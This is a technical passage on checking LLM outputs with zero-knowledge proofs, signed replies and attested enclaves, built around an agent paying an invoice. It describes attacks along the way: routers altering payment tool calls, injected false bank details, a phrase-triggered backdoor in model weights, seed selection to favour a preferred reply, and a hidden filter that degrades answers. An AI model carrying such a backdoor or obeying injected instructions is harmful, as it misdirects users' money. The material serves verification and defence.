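This arrangement pays the provider for a computation. Paying Acme for goods would instead require evidence of delivery. A program on a blockchain can't take part in a TLS session, so it would have to rely on a notary's signature, and anyone who stole the notary's key could sign false evidence to trigger the payment.

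### When the check needs a zero-knowledge proof

If the bank can see the limits, the payment and the delivery evidence, it can run the program itself, much as banks already enforce spending limits.

A proof becomes useful when the rules or the data are secret. A company may not want its bank to know the highest price it would pay each supplier, and the delivery record may contain other customers' orders. The company can publish a commitment to its rules and prove that a payment follows them. The public statement contains the payment, the commitment to the rules and a commitment to the list of earlier payments. The witness contains the rules, the list and the delivery record. The bank learns that the payment follows the rules, but not how far it was below the limit.

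Even so, anyone who can submit proposals and see which ones succeed can find the limit by raising the amount until one fails. The company would have to restrict who can submit proposals and how often.

Several companies sell or promote products for this purpose, but they claim more than their published evidence supports. openmatter says in *ZK Firewall* that its zkVM proofs show that an agent's tool calls followed the rules while hiding the names of the tools and the values passed to them. The proofs do reveal how many different tools the agent used. Primus Labs proposes a zkTLS proof at each critical step, such as one showing that an agent consulted a required data source before it traded. o1Labs' *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI* argues that neither permissions set beforehand nor logs examined afterwards prove anything about what an agent did. This is fair criticism of prompt instructions,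 which a model can disregard, and of logs that the host can edit. It doesn't apply to a spending limit that the bank enforces, because the agent can't override it.

### What a receipt leaves open

An authentic answer can still be false. If Acme runs the delivery system, it has a reason to mark goods as received before they arrive. A record from the carrier or the user's own warehouse would be better evidence, because neither gains anything when the bank pays Acme early.

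The check should also require recent evidence, because a status that was "received" on Monday may have changed on Tuesday, when someone found that the boxes were empty. The notary's statement therefore has to include the time of the session. Even then, the record may change between the query and the payment.

The bank's confirmation is similarly limited. Many payment services first reply that they have accepted an order for processing. The bank may later stop the payment because the account is short of funds or the order looks fraudulent, or the receiving bank may return it. A notarised copy of the first reply is genuine even if the payment is later stopped or returned. To show that the money left the account, the agent has to query the final status later, and only Acme or its bank can confirm that it arrived.

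None of this evidence shows that the agent did nothing else. The host selects which sessions to prove, so it can prove the payment to Acme and leave out a second payment to itself. A notarised bank statement for the whole period would show the second payment if it came from the same account. If the agent also has access to a company card or another account, the user needs statements for those too.

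## Checking a proof and reading what it establishes

Before the agent pays invoice 4417, the user's software receives the payment call and the provider's proof, then runs a verifier program that returns "accept" or "reject". The result is useful only if the software gives the program the right values, because a proof about the wrong model, an altered command or an old reply can also be valid.

### The procedure

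The software should take these steps in order:

1. Get the model commitment from a public list, not from the router or the reply. Otherwise a router could supply a cheaper model's commitment along with valid proofs for it.
2. Encode and hash the device's own copy of the request, including the app's instructions and the list of tools. A router that changed 250 euros to 2,500 can also return the changed request with the reply, so software that hashed the returned copy would find a perfect match.
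3. Compare the nonce with the one sent for this request, and the proved reply with the exact tool call that the app is about to execute. Without the nonce check, last week's reply would pass. If the software checks only the reply stored in the proof file, a router can deliver the genuine reply and proof alongside an altered payment.
4. Compare the protocol version, settings and security level with the user's minimum requirements. Otherwise a proof that covers one token, or makes only six random checks, counts as much as a proof of the whole reply.
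5. Run the verifier and treat every result other than "accept" as a rejection. If the app continues after a crash or a timeout, an attacker only has to send a damaged file.
6. If no valid proof arrives before a deadline, don't pay. An attacker who changed the payment can't produce a valid proof for it, but can delete the original one and hope that the app pays anyway.

The software may have to look up more than the commitment to the weights. *Sable* also needs a published hash of everything else that defines the calculation, such as scales and lookup tables. A server that supplied this hash could choose the tables, and therefore the results of softmax and the activation function. If the weights are open, anyone can recompute the commitment and the hash from the published weights and the conversion program. The verifier program also needs to come from an independent source, because a router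 could supply one that always prints "accept".

The second step depends on how the proof system treats text that the provider adds. In *Sable*, the user converts the text to tokens on their own device and must receive the whole sequence, including any system prompt. The user's software rejects a proof for a sequence with a hidden beginning. FlashProve-Next allows hidden prompts but ties them to the model commitment.

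### Settings and security levels

The fourth step is easy to neglect because the verifier program can accept a proof of a very weak claim. Song includes two thresholds in the public statement, one for the share of the computation that may be wrong and one for the share of generated tokens that may break the sampling rule. If both were set to 0.9, even a valid proof would establish very little. The user's software has to reject such a statement before checking the proof.

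*Sable*'s statement contains a decoding policy, which sets how randomly tokens are sampled, which tokens end a reply and the maximum length. If a provider could choose the maximum length, it could cut a warning off the end of a reply and still prove that the reply obeyed the stopping rule.

FlashProve can check every token of a reply instead of only one. According to *Sable*, it then applies a looser criterion than requiring each token to have the highest score, so "accept" is a weaker guarantee about each token.

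A security level describes the chance that a single attempt at forgery succeeds. *Sable*'s soundness error is 2⁻¹⁰³, so a forger who makes the 2⁶⁴ attempts that Song allows for succeeds with probability at most 2⁻³⁹, or about one in 550 billion. The 2⁻¹⁰³ figure already includes the protection from a puzzle that takes the prover about a billion hash computations for each new set of random queries, but it does not account for programming errors.

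*Sable*'s verifier compares the statement, the policy and the commitments with the published values before it begins the long calculation. This order reduces its workload because most malformed proofs fail early. The verifier must still run the full calculation to reject a proof whose only fault is in its last query, so a bank that checks proofs from strangers should limit how many each sender may submit.

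### When no proof arrives

A missing proof may have an innocent cause, such as an intermediate value outside the range that *Sable*'s integer model permits. The user can confirm this by running the model, but only if its weights are open. Song assumes that the provider publishes its refusal rules, its deadlines and a log of outages, so customers of a closed model can at least check the log when a proof is missing.

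The right response to a missing proof depends on what the app would do with the reply. An app can show a meeting summary labeled "unverified" while it waits for the proof. Before making an irreversible payment, it should stop and ask the user. It shouldn't switch automatically to a service without proofs, because an attacker could then trigger the switch by deleting one file.

### Keeping the preferred reply

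A provider that can choose the seed can run a command several times and prove whichever reply it likes. *Sable* removes most of this freedom by deriving the seed from the user's nonce, the model commitment, the command and the decoding policy, so each request has exactly one correct reply. The provider can still suppress a reply by reporting an error and waiting for the user's software to try again with a new nonce. If half of all seeds lead to a payment, a provider that suppresses the other replies can raise the chance of a payment from 50% to 75% with one retry and to about 94% with three. FlashProve-Next leaves more room for selection because the provider also contributes a nonce.

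*Sable* proposes two defences. Users can count the refusals for each command, or release the nonce only under an agreement that obliges the provider to answer. The software could also repeat a failed request with the same nonce, which produces the same seed and the same reply. Greedy decoding avoids the problem because the nonce then has no influence on the reply, and it is the simplest choice for payments.

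These defences protect a user who sends the command personally, but they protect a bank less well if it receives a finished proof from the company running the agent. The company chose the nonce and wrote the app's instructions, so it could have run the command 50 times with slightly different wording and forwarded only the result it preferred. To rule this out, the bank would have to fix the wording beforehand and supply the nonce itself.

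### Wrong payments with valid proofs

If every check succeeds, the user knows that the committed model produced this payment call from this request under the agreed settings, but the payment can still be wrong. A sampled proof also allows for some incorrect computation.

The model may have misread the command or followed an instruction in a document, such as the note with false bank details for Acme. Checking the payment against explicit limits can stop both errors if the limits cover them. If nobody made that check and the money went to a thief, the proof and the saved transcript together still show that the model received the note and that no router changed the payment afterwards. Investigators can then focus on who could write to the delivery record.

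The committed weights may themselves be poor, or they may contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only after a particular trigger. For example, a model could handle invoices correctly unless they contain a certain phrase, and then send the money elsewhere. An evaluator's signed report helps users avoid poor models, but 10,000 test invoices without the phrase would not reveal the backdoor. Because of the commitment, the provider can't later replace the weights and deny that the old ones misbehaved, and an investigator with access to the original weights can repeat the run. Gong and colleagues pointed out in July 2026 that a proof ties a reply to the committed weights but doesn't show that the provider did as much computing as the model's declared size suggests.

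A proof also does not show where or when the provider ran the model. Song's claim is that the provider holds a record of a run that fits the committed configuration, regardless of which chips produced it. A customer whose contract requires processing in a particular country needs other evidence of where the model ran.

### Text outside the proof

Providers often run other software alongside a model. A filter may block a command or replace the reply with a refusal, and a second model may write the summary of hidden reasoning that the user reads. Song excludes external filters and reasoning summaries from the current version's guarantee. Providers could cover them by committing to each of these models separately and proving its output.

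Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a filter included in the published description of Anthropic's Claude Fable in June 2026. A classifier would have looked for use of the model in "frontier LLM development", which the terms of service forbade, and the service would have degraded the model's behaviour without telling the user if it detected such use. Proofs would expose this if the service switched to other weights or inserted text outside the committed template, because it could not then prove the reply. But if the provider had committed to the classifier and the degraded mode in advance, every proof would pass.

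The user's app can also change text after the verifier has finished. It might display "Payment sent" when the proved reply was "Payment declined", or verify one payment and submit another. The verifier should therefore also display the reply and release the payment, and it should be small enough for an outside expert to review.

### Missing equations

A proof system enforces only the equations its designers wrote. If they forget one, a false calculation can satisfy all the others, and the verifier accepts it every time.

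*Sable* reports such a gap, found while the system was being built. One step multiplies a number by a power of two and requires the result to lie within a fixed range. If the result is out of range, an honest prover has to stop, but a cheating one could use the field's wrap-around to record a permitted number. Modulo 97, for example, it could double 45 and record −7 instead of 90. A random search constructed false results of this kind in the real system. The developers then added a limit on the input and a test that confirms the verifier rejects the forged values.

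*Sable* describes a similar danger in the step that rounds attention's queries and keys. If the step is written in the most obvious way, one equation involves numbers larger than the field's prime, so a prover could claim the coarsest permitted rounding for any row. Dividing the equation's terms by four keeps them small enough to prevent this.

When somebody discovers that a version of the proof system is missing an equation, earlier proofs from that version are no longer reliable evidence, even those made honestly. The software therefore has to check the protocol version, and users should keep the request, the reply and the nonce along with the proof. If the provider still has the weights, it can repeat the run and prove it again with the corrected system.

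### Attacks on the Fiat–Shamir method

Security analyses of the Fiat–Shamir method usually treat the hash function as perfectly random. Cryptographers had long known of artificial protocols that are secure under this assumption but fail with every real hash function. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) brought the problem much closer to practice by attacking a standard kind of proof system based on GKR, the protocol that zkGPT also uses.

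*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) summarises research showing that, for any hash function a designer might choose, one can construct a calculation tailored to that function for which the proof system accepts a false result. Roughly, the calculation contains the hash function, so its values can depend on questions that should have been unpredictable.

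The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), used the result to warn that idealised models can make people confident in schemes that are "totally insecure in the real world". The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the work exciting in theory but expected no practical attacks, because the vulnerable calculations are still highly contrived. He added that the result rules out a general proof that Fiat-Shamir is secure.

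The attack's main requirement is that the attacker choose the calculation, which is hard with a language model because the architecture is public and users can see that it is an ordinary transformer. The provider does choose the weights, and no general theorem rules out an attack through them, but such an attack would have to work within the transformer's fixed structure. A zkVM gives an attacker more freedom because it can run any program, so users should accept zkVM proofs only for programs that they or someone they trust has reviewed.

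Ordinary programming mistakes are a more immediate concern. Developers of several proof systems have left the public statement out of the hash, which allows the prover to choose the statement after seeing the questions. Suppose the verifier's last check is

5a + 11b = 36 (modulo 97),

where a and b are values in the public statement and the hash function produced 5 and 11. If the hash didn't include a and b, a cheating prover can set a to 50 and solve for b. The answer is 7, because 250 + 77 = 327, which leaves a remainder of 36. If a is an amount of money and b is a field that nobody reads, the prover has just chosen the amount.

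### What FlashProve's formal proofs cover

Reviewers can easily miss mistakes like these in a long paper, so developers increasingly write their security proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that their protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge.

Pogorelec reports that the developers also released two verifiers. One is written in C++ and is fast and meant for everyday use. The other is written in Lean and is slow, but the developers proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ verifier handles ordinary proofs correctly but weaker evidence that it rejects forgeries, because an attacker would look for a file the testers didn't think of. For a large payment, the user could run both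 verifiers and pay only if both accept.

FlashProve's prover has not been formally verified. This hardly affects a user who wants to know which model produced a reply, because a correct verifier rejects false statements even if the prover is faulty. It matters more to a provider with secret weights. The prover must add the randomness that hides the weights, and a mistake in that step could leak them even if every proof passes.

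FlashProve therefore exists in three versions: the protocol in the paper, the protocol in Lean, and the programs that run. Its developers don't promise that all three match. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the paper, and the developers supply an interactive viewer for this.

The Lean proof in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* covers an interactive protocol in which the verifier draws truly random questions, but the program that people run derives its questions from a hash function. The proof therefore doesn't cover the hashing step, which is the step Khovratovich and colleagues attacked. The paper states this clearly, but a user who reads only "machine-checked" would not know it.

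### An error that formalisation exposed

The company Succinct used Lean to check VEIL, a method that adds zero knowledge to existing hash-based proof systems for about 3% more proving work. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 turned about 30 pages of new arguments into Lean. Anthropic lists Dalal as a contributor to FlashProve.

The work showed that the paper was wrong to call one protocol perfectly zero-knowledge. That would mean an honest verifier working on its own could have produced records of the conversation with exactly the same probabilities as the real ones. The probabilities differed very slightly, so the protocol was only "statistically" zero-knowledge. People had missed the error, which made no difference in practice because real implementations also use the Fiat–Shamir method.

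The definitions and theorem statements caused more trouble than the proofs. Lean can't tell whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant, so people had to compare the two by hand, which for a full protocol can mean reading a thousand lines. They found two kinds of mistake:

- Claude sometimes swapped the order of "for every" and "there exists". "For every lock there is a key that opens it" is a very different claim from "There is a key that opens every lock".
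- Claude defined cheating provers that were too weak, because in later rounds they lacked information that a real attacker would have. A soundness theorem with this definition says nothing about attackers with a better memory.

With either mistake, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Dalal recommends writing the definitions by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model. The human work took one to two times as long as writing the paper, while formalisation by traditional methods takes about ten times as long.

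Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise conclude that for software in general, as AI makes formal proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes stating what the software should do. Lean can also contain errors. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a recent bug in Lean's proof checker and advises readers to run certain tests before relying on AI-written Lean code.

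### Proving the equations and the running code

Other projects apply formal verification to the gaps that a proof about the protocol leaves open. Succinct's *SP1 Lean* addresses missing equations in SP1, the company's zkVM, by proving that any values satisfying the equations SP1 enforces for each processor instruction give the correct result. For example, no false sum can satisfy the equations for addition. *Sable*'s multiplication step lacked this property until the developers added the limit. *Sable* gives a pen-and-paper proof that the corrected equations have only one solution, and lists a machine-checked proof of the protocol as future work.

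Even a finished Lean proof can depend on unproved assumptions, called axioms. A review by the Ethereum Foundation found four explicit axioms in the SP1 proofs, including one stating that a particular interface of the simulated processor is switched off. If an axiom is false, the theorems that depend on it may be false too, so readers of a formal proof need a list of its axioms as well as its theorems. Song labels each claim in the FlashProve-Next paper as machine-checked, proved on paper, assumed, measured, estimated or open. The paper's Lean code contains 696 definitions and theorems and no unfinished proofs. Song also supplies a verifier in Rust and a separate one in Python, so users can compare the two results.

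Developers can also extend a proof to the program that runs. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) did this in *AlphaProof Code* for the encryption software of the messaging app Signal. Their AI agents proved security properties of its unmodified machine code, the instructions that the processor executes. A computer checks the roughly 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines that define the security properties and the processor's behaviour. With a similar proof for FlashProve's C++ verifier, users would no longer have to rely on tests showing that it agrees with the Lean verifier.

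## What verification costs

A provider needs far more computing time to serve replies with proofs than without them. For a short request, that time can still cost less than a cent. For the user, the main drawback is the wait, because the proof arrives one to four minutes after the reply and the user's software then has to download and check a large file.

### Where the work comes from

*Sable* gives a detailed count of a prover's work. To prove a text of 4,096 tokens with Qwen2.5-32B, the prover commits to about 83 billion intermediate values (20 million per token) and makes about 108 billion lookups (26 million per token). Running the model takes more than 30 billion multiplications per token, but sumcheck lets the prover avoid proving each one separately, so most of the prover's work comes from other operations.

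Committing is slow because the prover encodes the values into tables twice as long and then hashes them. The cost model in *Sable* puts each committed value at about 0.23 billionths of a second on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU). At that rate, the commitments for this text take about 19 seconds. The model puts each lookup at about 0.15 billionths of a second.

Field arithmetic adds computation. In the larger field that *Sable* uses for its random challenges, each element consists of four ordinary numbers. Multiplying two elements directly takes 16 small multiplications, and the results must then be reduced modulo the prime. The matrix units that make GPUs fast at running models are not designed for this arithmetic.

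Memory limits how much the prover can keep. Processing a text of 16,384 tokens produces about 600 billion values, which would fill 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. *Sable*'s prover therefore keeps one layer's values at a time and recomputes others when it needs them again, but it still used up to 72 GiB of GPU memory and 175 GiB of system memory.

Even this detailed count underestimates the proving time for short texts. The proof for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds, about 2.5 times the central prediction. Part of the gap comes from about 3,800 very small steps per layer, each of which takes 12 to 18 millionths of a second however little it computes. At 16,384 tokens, these steps make up a smaller share of the total time, and the proof took about 1.6 times as long as predicted.

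### Dividing the cost between provider and user

The provider commits to the weights once, then must compute a proof for each request. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in the same way to prove a model's score on questions chosen by an auditor. The trainer commits to the weights once and to the intermediate values again for every audit, so the auditor can ask new questions without the trainer having to recommit to the weights.

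Designers can shift some of the remaining burden from the user to the provider. *Sable*'s proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, which an auditor can handle but a phone user would not want to download with every reply. The prover could shrink it by producing a second, smaller proof that the first one passes verification, much as ZK-DeepSeek merges its proofs. *Sable* estimates that the first such step would add about 10% to the proving work, but the system doesn't yet have all the parts needed to do this.

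### Published speeds and sizes

In the table, the figures for zkLLM's speed and for zkGPT come from *Sable*'s comparison of earlier systems, and those for zkAgent come from Wang and colleagues. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* collects the figures for NanoZK and the start-up Attestable. Dashes mark missing figures.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens | Proving speed | Proof size | Checking time |
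|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | A100 | 2,048 | 2.6 tokens/s | about 200 kB | – |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 16-core processor | – | 21.8 s in total | – | – |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | – | 512 | 2.5 tokens/s | – | 0.42 s |
| NanoZK | one layer of GPT-2 Small's width | GPU | – | 68 s per layer (projection) | – | – |
| ZK-DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights | – | – | – | the same for any model size | – |
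| Attestable (company figures) | Gemma 4 31B | H100 | one text of 16K or four of 4K | 53 or 77 tokens/s | 4.35–7.92 MiB | 0.16–0.65 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 44 tokens/s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | H100 | 24 requests of 1,024 | 111 tokens/s | 18.78 MB per request | 17 s |

Several rows can't be ranked against the others. zkGPT's time is listed without a token count, ZK-DeepSeek has no timing here, and NanoZK's figure is a projection for a single layer. In NanoZK's measurements for attention, the time rose from 0.9 seconds with vectors of 16 numbers to 184 seconds with vectors of 256, so the proof took about 200 times as long for a 16-fold increase in width. zkAgent's speed applies to GPT-2, which is far smaller than the model in FlashProve's test.

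Dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and the number of weights each token uses makes the remaining systems easier to compare. By this measure, zkLLM takes about 30 trillionths of a second, FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths, and *Sable* takes between 0.48 and 0.75 trillionths for Qwen2.5-32B. Newer hardware explains part of the improvement over zkLLM. The systems also provide different guarantees, because *Sable* doesn't hide the weights and zkLLM doesn't prove how the model selected each token. Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds for 512 tokens on a model with 13 billion weights, which is faster than zkLLM by the same measure, but their figure covers only selected operations.

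Attestable's speeds correspond to 0.42 and 0.61 trillionths of a second if Gemma uses all its weights for every token. These speeds are plausible because two systems with public code reach similar values. The small proofs and fast checks are harder to assess. noze points out that, by 12 August, Attestable had not named its proof system or published a security analysis, proving times, memory requirements or code that others could run. The company called the numbers "alpha results". Anthropic also ran its own tests of FlashProve, but it released the code and used a public model, so others can repeat them.

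The number of active weights is a poor predictor of how long it takes to generate a proof for a mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth as many weights per token as Qwen2.5-32B, but its proof for 4,096 tokens in *Sable* took 84.7 seconds, compared with 92.5 seconds for Qwen2.5-32B. The attention computation doesn't shrink when fewer experts are active, and the prover still has to handle the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights.

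### A budget for one request

Suppose the command to pay invoice 4417, the delivery system's answer and the model's payment call together fill 1,024 tokens, the most that FlashProve accepts. At about 110 tokens per second, the request's share of the proving work is about 9.3 seconds on one H100. The user waits much longer, because the H100 reaches this speed by working on 24 requests at once. Razzaq gives speeds for three batch sizes, from which the other figures follow:

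| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second | Time until the batch is finished | GPU time per request | Cost per request at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 s | 59 s | 4.1 cents |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221–226 s | 9.2–9.4 s | 0.65 cents |
| 64 | 123.31 | about 530 s | 8.3 s | 0.58 cents |

Proving the invoice alone rather than in a batch cuts the wait from nearly four minutes to one, but uses more than six times as much GPU time. Increasing the batch to 64 saves little more GPU time, and FlashProve describes that size as unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory.

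*Sable* cites $2.50 an hour as the public rate for an RTX PRO 6000. The paper's cost model rates this card about equal to an H100 for proving, so the price gives a reasonable first estimate. Costs rise in proportion to the hourly rate, so at $5 an hour the proof in a batch of 24 would cost 1.3 cents. The machine also needs about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which may raise its rental price.

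Adding GPUs lets a provider prove more batches at the same time, but it doesn't make any one batch finish sooner. A busy provider receives enough requests to fill a batch almost immediately. A small provider that receives one request a minute would need more than 20 minutes to collect 24 requests, so it would often do better to prove them one at a time.

The setup adds almost no time to each request. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, or 0.14 milliseconds per request when spread over the roughly 16 million requests that a commitment can cover. *Sable* gives the limit for one commitment as 688,127 batches, so reaching 16 million requires 24 requests in every batch. A provider that proved every payment alone would use up the commitment after 688,127 payments.

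If the provider handled a million requests a day in full batches, a commitment would last about 16 days. The provider would then have to publish a new one and show that it covers the same weights. Users would also have to download another 6.5 megabytes.

At that volume, the provider would need about 108 H100s running day and night, at a cost of roughly $6,500 a day if each GPU costs $2.50 an hour. The proofs would fill about 18.8 terabytes a day, or nearly 7,000 terabytes a year. The provider can delete a proof once the user has downloaded it, but a company that wants to show its payments to an auditor has to keep its own copies. At 1,000 payments a day, the copies take up about 7 terabytes a year.

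A user can download the 18.78-megabyte proof in about three seconds at 50 megabits per second. Pogorelec reports that checking it takes 21 seconds with one processor thread and 17 seconds with 24. Because the extra threads save only four seconds, a bank with many proofs to check should give each proof its own thread. If the threads didn't slow one another down, 24 threads could check 24 proofs in about 21 seconds.

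### What the overhead figure measures

Proving overhead is the computing time for a proof divided by the computing time for running the model. Pogorelec puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 across the test runs and about 94 at the heaviest load. The baseline is vLLM, a popular program for serving models, running Llama 4 Maverick in an 8-bit format on eight H100s. The ratio uses GPU time, so it accounts for the baseline's use of eight chips.

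These ratios imply that ordinary serving handled about 8,000 to 10,000 tokens per second on each H100. The 1,024-token request would then take 0.10 to 0.13 seconds of GPU time, compared with 9.3 seconds for the proof. The overhead is highest under heavy load because vLLM uses the chips more efficiently when it processes more requests together, while the prover's speed stays the same.

According to Song, the baseline is the time for prefill, in which a model processes all of a prompt's tokens at once. Writing a reply takes more GPU time per token because the model has to run again for each one. The proof takes about as long either way, so the overhead should be lower than 72 for a request with a long reply.

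*Sable*'s measurements show how much the overhead depends on the baseline. Its 92.5-second proof took 50 times as long as running the same integer model in the developers' own serving software, and about 90 times as long as running an 8-bit version in SGLang, another serving program. Both comparisons include writing 16 tokens. SGLang read the 4,096-token prompt in 0.46 seconds, so the overhead would be about 200 times if measured against reading alone.

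Some published ratios of proving time to running time don't match the timings behind them. noze found that *The Cost of Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, reports 0.008 seconds to run a small network and 0.6 seconds to prove the run. The ratio is 75, but the paper gives it as roughly 1,000.

Proving every chat message would be very expensive for a provider at an overhead of 72 to 94 times. For a single payment of 250 euros, the same overhead comes to less than a cent, so it makes sense for providers to offer proofs on request and charge for them.

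### Longer texts and agent sessions

The budget above applies to very short requests, while agent sessions often run to tens of thousands of tokens. Splitting a session into 1,024-token pieces wouldn't avoid FlashProve's limit, because a proof for the last piece would also have to cover the vectors that attention uses from earlier pieces.

Attention also requires more computation per token in longer texts. In a text of n tokens, attention compares n(n + 1)/2 pairs of tokens under the causal mask, counting each token's pair with itself. A text of 1,024 tokens has about 525,000 pairs, and one of 32,768 tokens has about 537 million. The second text is 32 times as long but has more than 1,000 times as many pairs.

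*Sable* measured how text length affects proving time, using 16,384 tokens. Proving them took 253 seconds as four separate texts and 398 seconds as one long text. The long text has four times as many token pairs as the four short ones together. If attention explains the whole difference, it took about 48 seconds for the short texts and 193 seconds for the long one, and the other work took about 205 seconds in both cases.

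Extrapolating on this basis, a session of 65,536 tokens would take about 65 minutes to prove and cost about $2.70. Attention would account for almost four-fifths of the time. Such a proof would need a prover that uses memory differently, because *Sable*'s ran out of memory on a 96-gigabyte card with a text of 32,000 tokens. Attestable also limited texts to 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B can accept.

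An app can avoid most of this proving work by having the model make the final decision in a separate short request. The agent first reads emails, searches for the delivery record and drafts the payment in a long session without a proof. The app then starts a new conversation that contains only the user's original command, the authenticated delivery status and Acme's stored bank details. The model produces the payment call from these, and the provider proves only this run. The app has to assemble the short request by fixed rules, because if the agent wrote it, false bank details from the long session could end up in it.

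Handling the invoice takes three runs of the model, but the user doesn't have to wait for three proofs in a row. The delivery status query changes nothing, so the app can continue without waiting for its proof and hold only the payment. The provider can prove the query in the meantime if it has a free GPU. The proof of the final message to the user can come later, since nothing depends on that message. Three proofs in full batches would cost about 2 cents.

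### Which actions can wait for a proof

A four-minute delay makes no difference when paying an invoice due on Friday, running payroll, deleting an old archive or publishing a report. An evaluator can also send all its test questions first and check the proofs overnight.

If an action is easy to undo, the agent can perform it immediately and reverse it if the proof fails or doesn't arrive. This suits a calendar entry or a hotel booking with free cancellation. A bank transfer is usually hard to reverse, but the bank could mark it as pending and release the money only after checking the proof. The payee would see the pending payment, but a thief could not withdraw the money before the check.

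Other actions lose their value during the wait. A ticket price may be guaranteed for only two minutes, and a person on the phone won't accept a minute's pause before every answer. An agent should block a stolen bank card first and check afterwards, because an unnecessary block is an inconvenience, while several minutes' delay gives the thief time to spend money.

Coding agents are a difficult case because they make many tool calls that depend on one another. If an agent made 40 calls and waited for a proof each time, the proofs would add about 39 minutes if generated one at a time, or about two and a half hours if generated in batches of 24. The checks would add another 11 minutes. It is more practical to put the agent in a sealed environment that has no passwords or access to customer data, and let it work there without waiting. The app then requires a proof, or a check that takes less computation,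 only before the finished code leaves that environment.

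## Other ways to check, and how to choose

Some checks add only milliseconds to a request, while a proof can take minutes. These faster checks require the user to trust the provider, a chip maker, or a checker who holds the weights, or to trust that one of several servers is honest.

### Replies signed by the provider

If the user distrusts only the router, the provider can sign each reply together with the command it answers. The user's software checks the signature with the provider's public key. A router that changes the account number in a payment can't produce a matching signature. Connecting directly to the provider gives the same protection and is simpler for users who don't need a router.

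Routers often reformat replies, which would invalidate a signature over the exact bytes. The sign-c system from Luo and colleagues therefore signs only the parts that an agent executes, such as a tool's name and the values passed to it, and puts them into a standard form first. A small program on the user's device checks the signature before the agent receives the tool call. It also signs the outgoing request, so the provider can detect a changed command. The program requires a signature on every reply, so a router can't avoid the check by deleting the signature.

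In tests with Claude Opus 4.6, altered replies redirected the agent about 75% of the time without sign-c and never with it. The system added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to replies that took the model about 18 seconds. It accepted all 694 unaltered replies, which is consistent with it wrongly rejecting up to about one in 230. The researchers ran the signing software on their own router, not at a provider. They didn't test streamed replies that a router had reassembled, or replies converted from one provider's format to another's. Unaltered replies of these kinds might be rejected more often.

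sign-c leaves the readable text unsigned, so a router could still change "Payment declined" to "Payment sent". Guan (2026), in *AEX*, describes a format that covers the whole reply. For a reply that arrives in pieces, the provider computes a chain of hashes. Leaving out fixed labels, the value after piece i is

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ∥ H(i ∥ pieceᵢ)),

where H is SHA-256 and c₀ depends on the request. Removing, adding or reordering a piece changes the last value, which the provider signs. The user's app can also declare that certain fields were absent from its request, so a router can't quietly add a list of tools. Checking took between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds at the median, on a single computer with a simulated provider.

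Neither system protects against a dishonest provider. Guan states that a valid signature doesn't show which weights ran, whether there was a hidden prompt, or whether the signer was honest. Song objects that such a receipt comes from the party whose cheating the user wants to detect. The receipt can still help in a dispute, because a provider that signed a reply naming one model can't later deny that it named that model.

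Signatures take little computation, but users can't add them without the provider's help. Wu and colleagues found that the relay services they tested in October 2026 offered neither signatures nor attestation.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area isolated from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The hardware hashes the software loaded into the enclave and produces an attestation by signing the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user compares the hash with that of software they have approved.

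Xie and colleagues used this method to build a router called AEGIS, which works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the source code of the enclave program. The user reviews it, builds the program and records its hash.
2. Before sending a command, the user's device sends a nonce. The enclave returns an attestation that contains the nonce, the program's hash and a hash of the certificate for its encrypted connection.
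3. If all three match, the device sends the command over that connection, which ends inside the enclave.
4. The enclave forwards the unchanged text to a provider on a list built into the program, and returns the reply unchanged.

Account selection and billing run outside the enclave, so the operator can manage the service without reading the messages. AEGIS therefore also stops a router from copying passwords, which a signature or a proof of the model's run can't do. The operator still sees the size and timing of the encrypted messages. Xie and colleagues warn that an observer can sometimes reconstruct text from these, because a streamed reply reveals the length of each token.

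AEGIS was tested against four kinds of attack: altered tool calls, swapped software packages, changes that took effect only after a trigger, and theft of credentials. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, of which 3.7 came from work that an ordinary router also does. A 4-megabyte request took an extra 183 milliseconds.

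The enclave program has only 851 lines, so it is practical to review. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a small test version and asked two AI coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. A malicious author would probably hide a fault more carefully than the researchers did.

AEGIS assumes an honest provider. Checking the provider as well requires running the model itself in attested hardware. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured the resulting slowdown with Llama 3 8B on one H100. Tokens per second fell by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15%, from 117 to 99, with a single request. They didn't test models that need several chips. The attestation must cover the weights as well as the program, or the provider could load a cheaper model into approved software.

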